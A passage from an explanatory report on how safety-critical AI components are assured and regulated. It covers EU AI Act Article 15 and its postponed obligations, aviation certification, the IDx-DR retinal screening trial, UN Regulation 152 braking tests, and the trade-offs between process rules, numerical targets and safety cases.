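| ISO 21448 | Gives examples | No, developers set and justify them | Partly, through the link from target to risk |
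| ISO/PAS 8800 | Gives examples | No | Partly, through the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | Requires indicators that developers choose | No | Partly, through data from operation |
| IEC 61508 | For the safety function, not for AI | Yes, for the safety function | Not for AI metrics |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Discusses properties of AI | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Parts 1 and 2 | Yes, for robustness | No | No |
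| AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | No |

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. Robustness means resilience to errors and faults in the system or its environment. The Act suggests achieving it through redundancy, such as backup and fail-safe plans. Cybersecurity includes protection against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. Article 9 also requires developers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance.

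The Act does not define "appropriate" numerically. Suppose the developers of the roadside pedestrian detector choose recall as their metric, set a threshold of 90% and measure 92%. They have declared a metric and met their threshold, but have not shown that 90% is enough. Article 15 instructs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which shows that lawmakers knew these methods were not yet settled.

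Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards for the Act, including one on accuracy and robustness, but the work has taken longer than planned.

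The delay contributed to a change in the law. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that on 29 June 2026 EU governments approved postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the postponement is meant to allow time for harmonised standards and support measures. The duties will cover a system in use before these dates only if its design later changes significantly. Developers will therefore have to decide whether retraining a network is a significant change.

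Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to many safety-critical systems. According to Mondaq, the Act relies on sector laws to incorporate its AI requirements for motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail. The hypothetical car would therefore have to meet vehicle rules, and an aircraft's sign detector would have to meet the rules that EASA is now preparing.

### AI components with approval

CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026 and then undergo continuous safety assessment in service. EASA's overview of September 2026 lists guidance, proposed rules and research but does not mention such an approval. AVweb describes a cockpit assistant and other AI systems as finalists in an EASA competition that month, but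 the competition was a demonstration and not a safety approval.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient. Before the trial that supported the decision, the developers set goals of 85% for recall and 82.5% for specificity. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for recall began at 81.8%, so the true recall might have been below the goal.

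The trial was stronger evidence than a benchmark because nurses and other staff used the system on patients in ordinary clinics. The researchers measured how well the system detects the disease by comparing its answers with those of expert graders. They did not measure whether clinics with the system prevented more blindness. Better detection may prevent blindness, since doctors can treat the disease, but that also depends on whether patients attend their follow-up appointments.

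Many cars have emergency brakes that detect people with neural networks, but regulators often approve the braking system without assessing the network separately. Under UN Regulation 152, testers drive the car towards a pedestrian dummy at several speeds and repeat each test. The brake can pass even if it fails in up to 10% of the pedestrian runs. A brake that failed on one run in 20 would therefore have a good chance of passing, whereas the hypothetical car's network may fail on no more than one demand in 20,000.

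The low requirement is defensible for a system that supports a driver who remains responsible. Even an automatic brake that fails 5% of the times it is needed could prevent many deaths if it seldom brakes needlessly. The tests also measure braking directly, so nobody has to prove that recall predicts it. But they use only a few standard dummies on a track, and a pass does not justify removing the driver.

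### Process, argument or number

Supporters of process-based assurance argue that regulators should control how developers build a system, because tests cannot cover every situation. DO-178C works this way, and its good service record is the best evidence for the approach. A disciplined process can prevent mixed-up data, undocumented changes and leaks between training and test sets. But reviewers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, so two teams that followed the same process perfectly could still produce networks with very different miss rates.

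The case for numerical targets is that they make clear what a system has to achieve. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks verifiable risk thresholds and points to aviation, where a critical function may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. That limit comes from the safety assessment of the whole system, which makes the example less helpful than it seems. Aviation combines the limit with a process for the system's code.

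A more practical way to set a performance target is to compare the AI system with an existing one. In a notice on AI, the British Military Aviation Authority tells developers to consider whether the targets for the approach that AI replaces or supports are still acceptable. If they are, MAA (2025) suggests showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". For example, if a conventional warning system misses one obstacle in 1,000, the AI version should miss no more than that overall. The comparison still requires a realistic test, and a better overall rate could hide a new weakness, such as missing every power line.

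A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment, connects such numbers to the rest of the evidence. For the hypothetical car, the main claim might be that failures to brake stay within 10⁻⁵ per hour. Supporting claims would cover how often people step into the road, how many of them the network misses across all three images, and whether the brakes work. Recall could be evidence only if the developers also explained why it predicts how many people the network will miss. A reviewer who finds that explanation weak can reject the claim even if recall is high.

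This is an advantage over a list of thresholds, but the quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and review it. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. Developers of an AI component could make the same assumption after years of good test scores. Independent reviewers therefore need access to the test data and the freedom to look for evidence against each claim.

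Numerical targets can make this review stricter, because without a stated failure rate developers can call almost any result "appropriate". If a safety case must support a stated rate, reviewers can calculate how many demands the tests needed and check whether the assumed independence is realistic.
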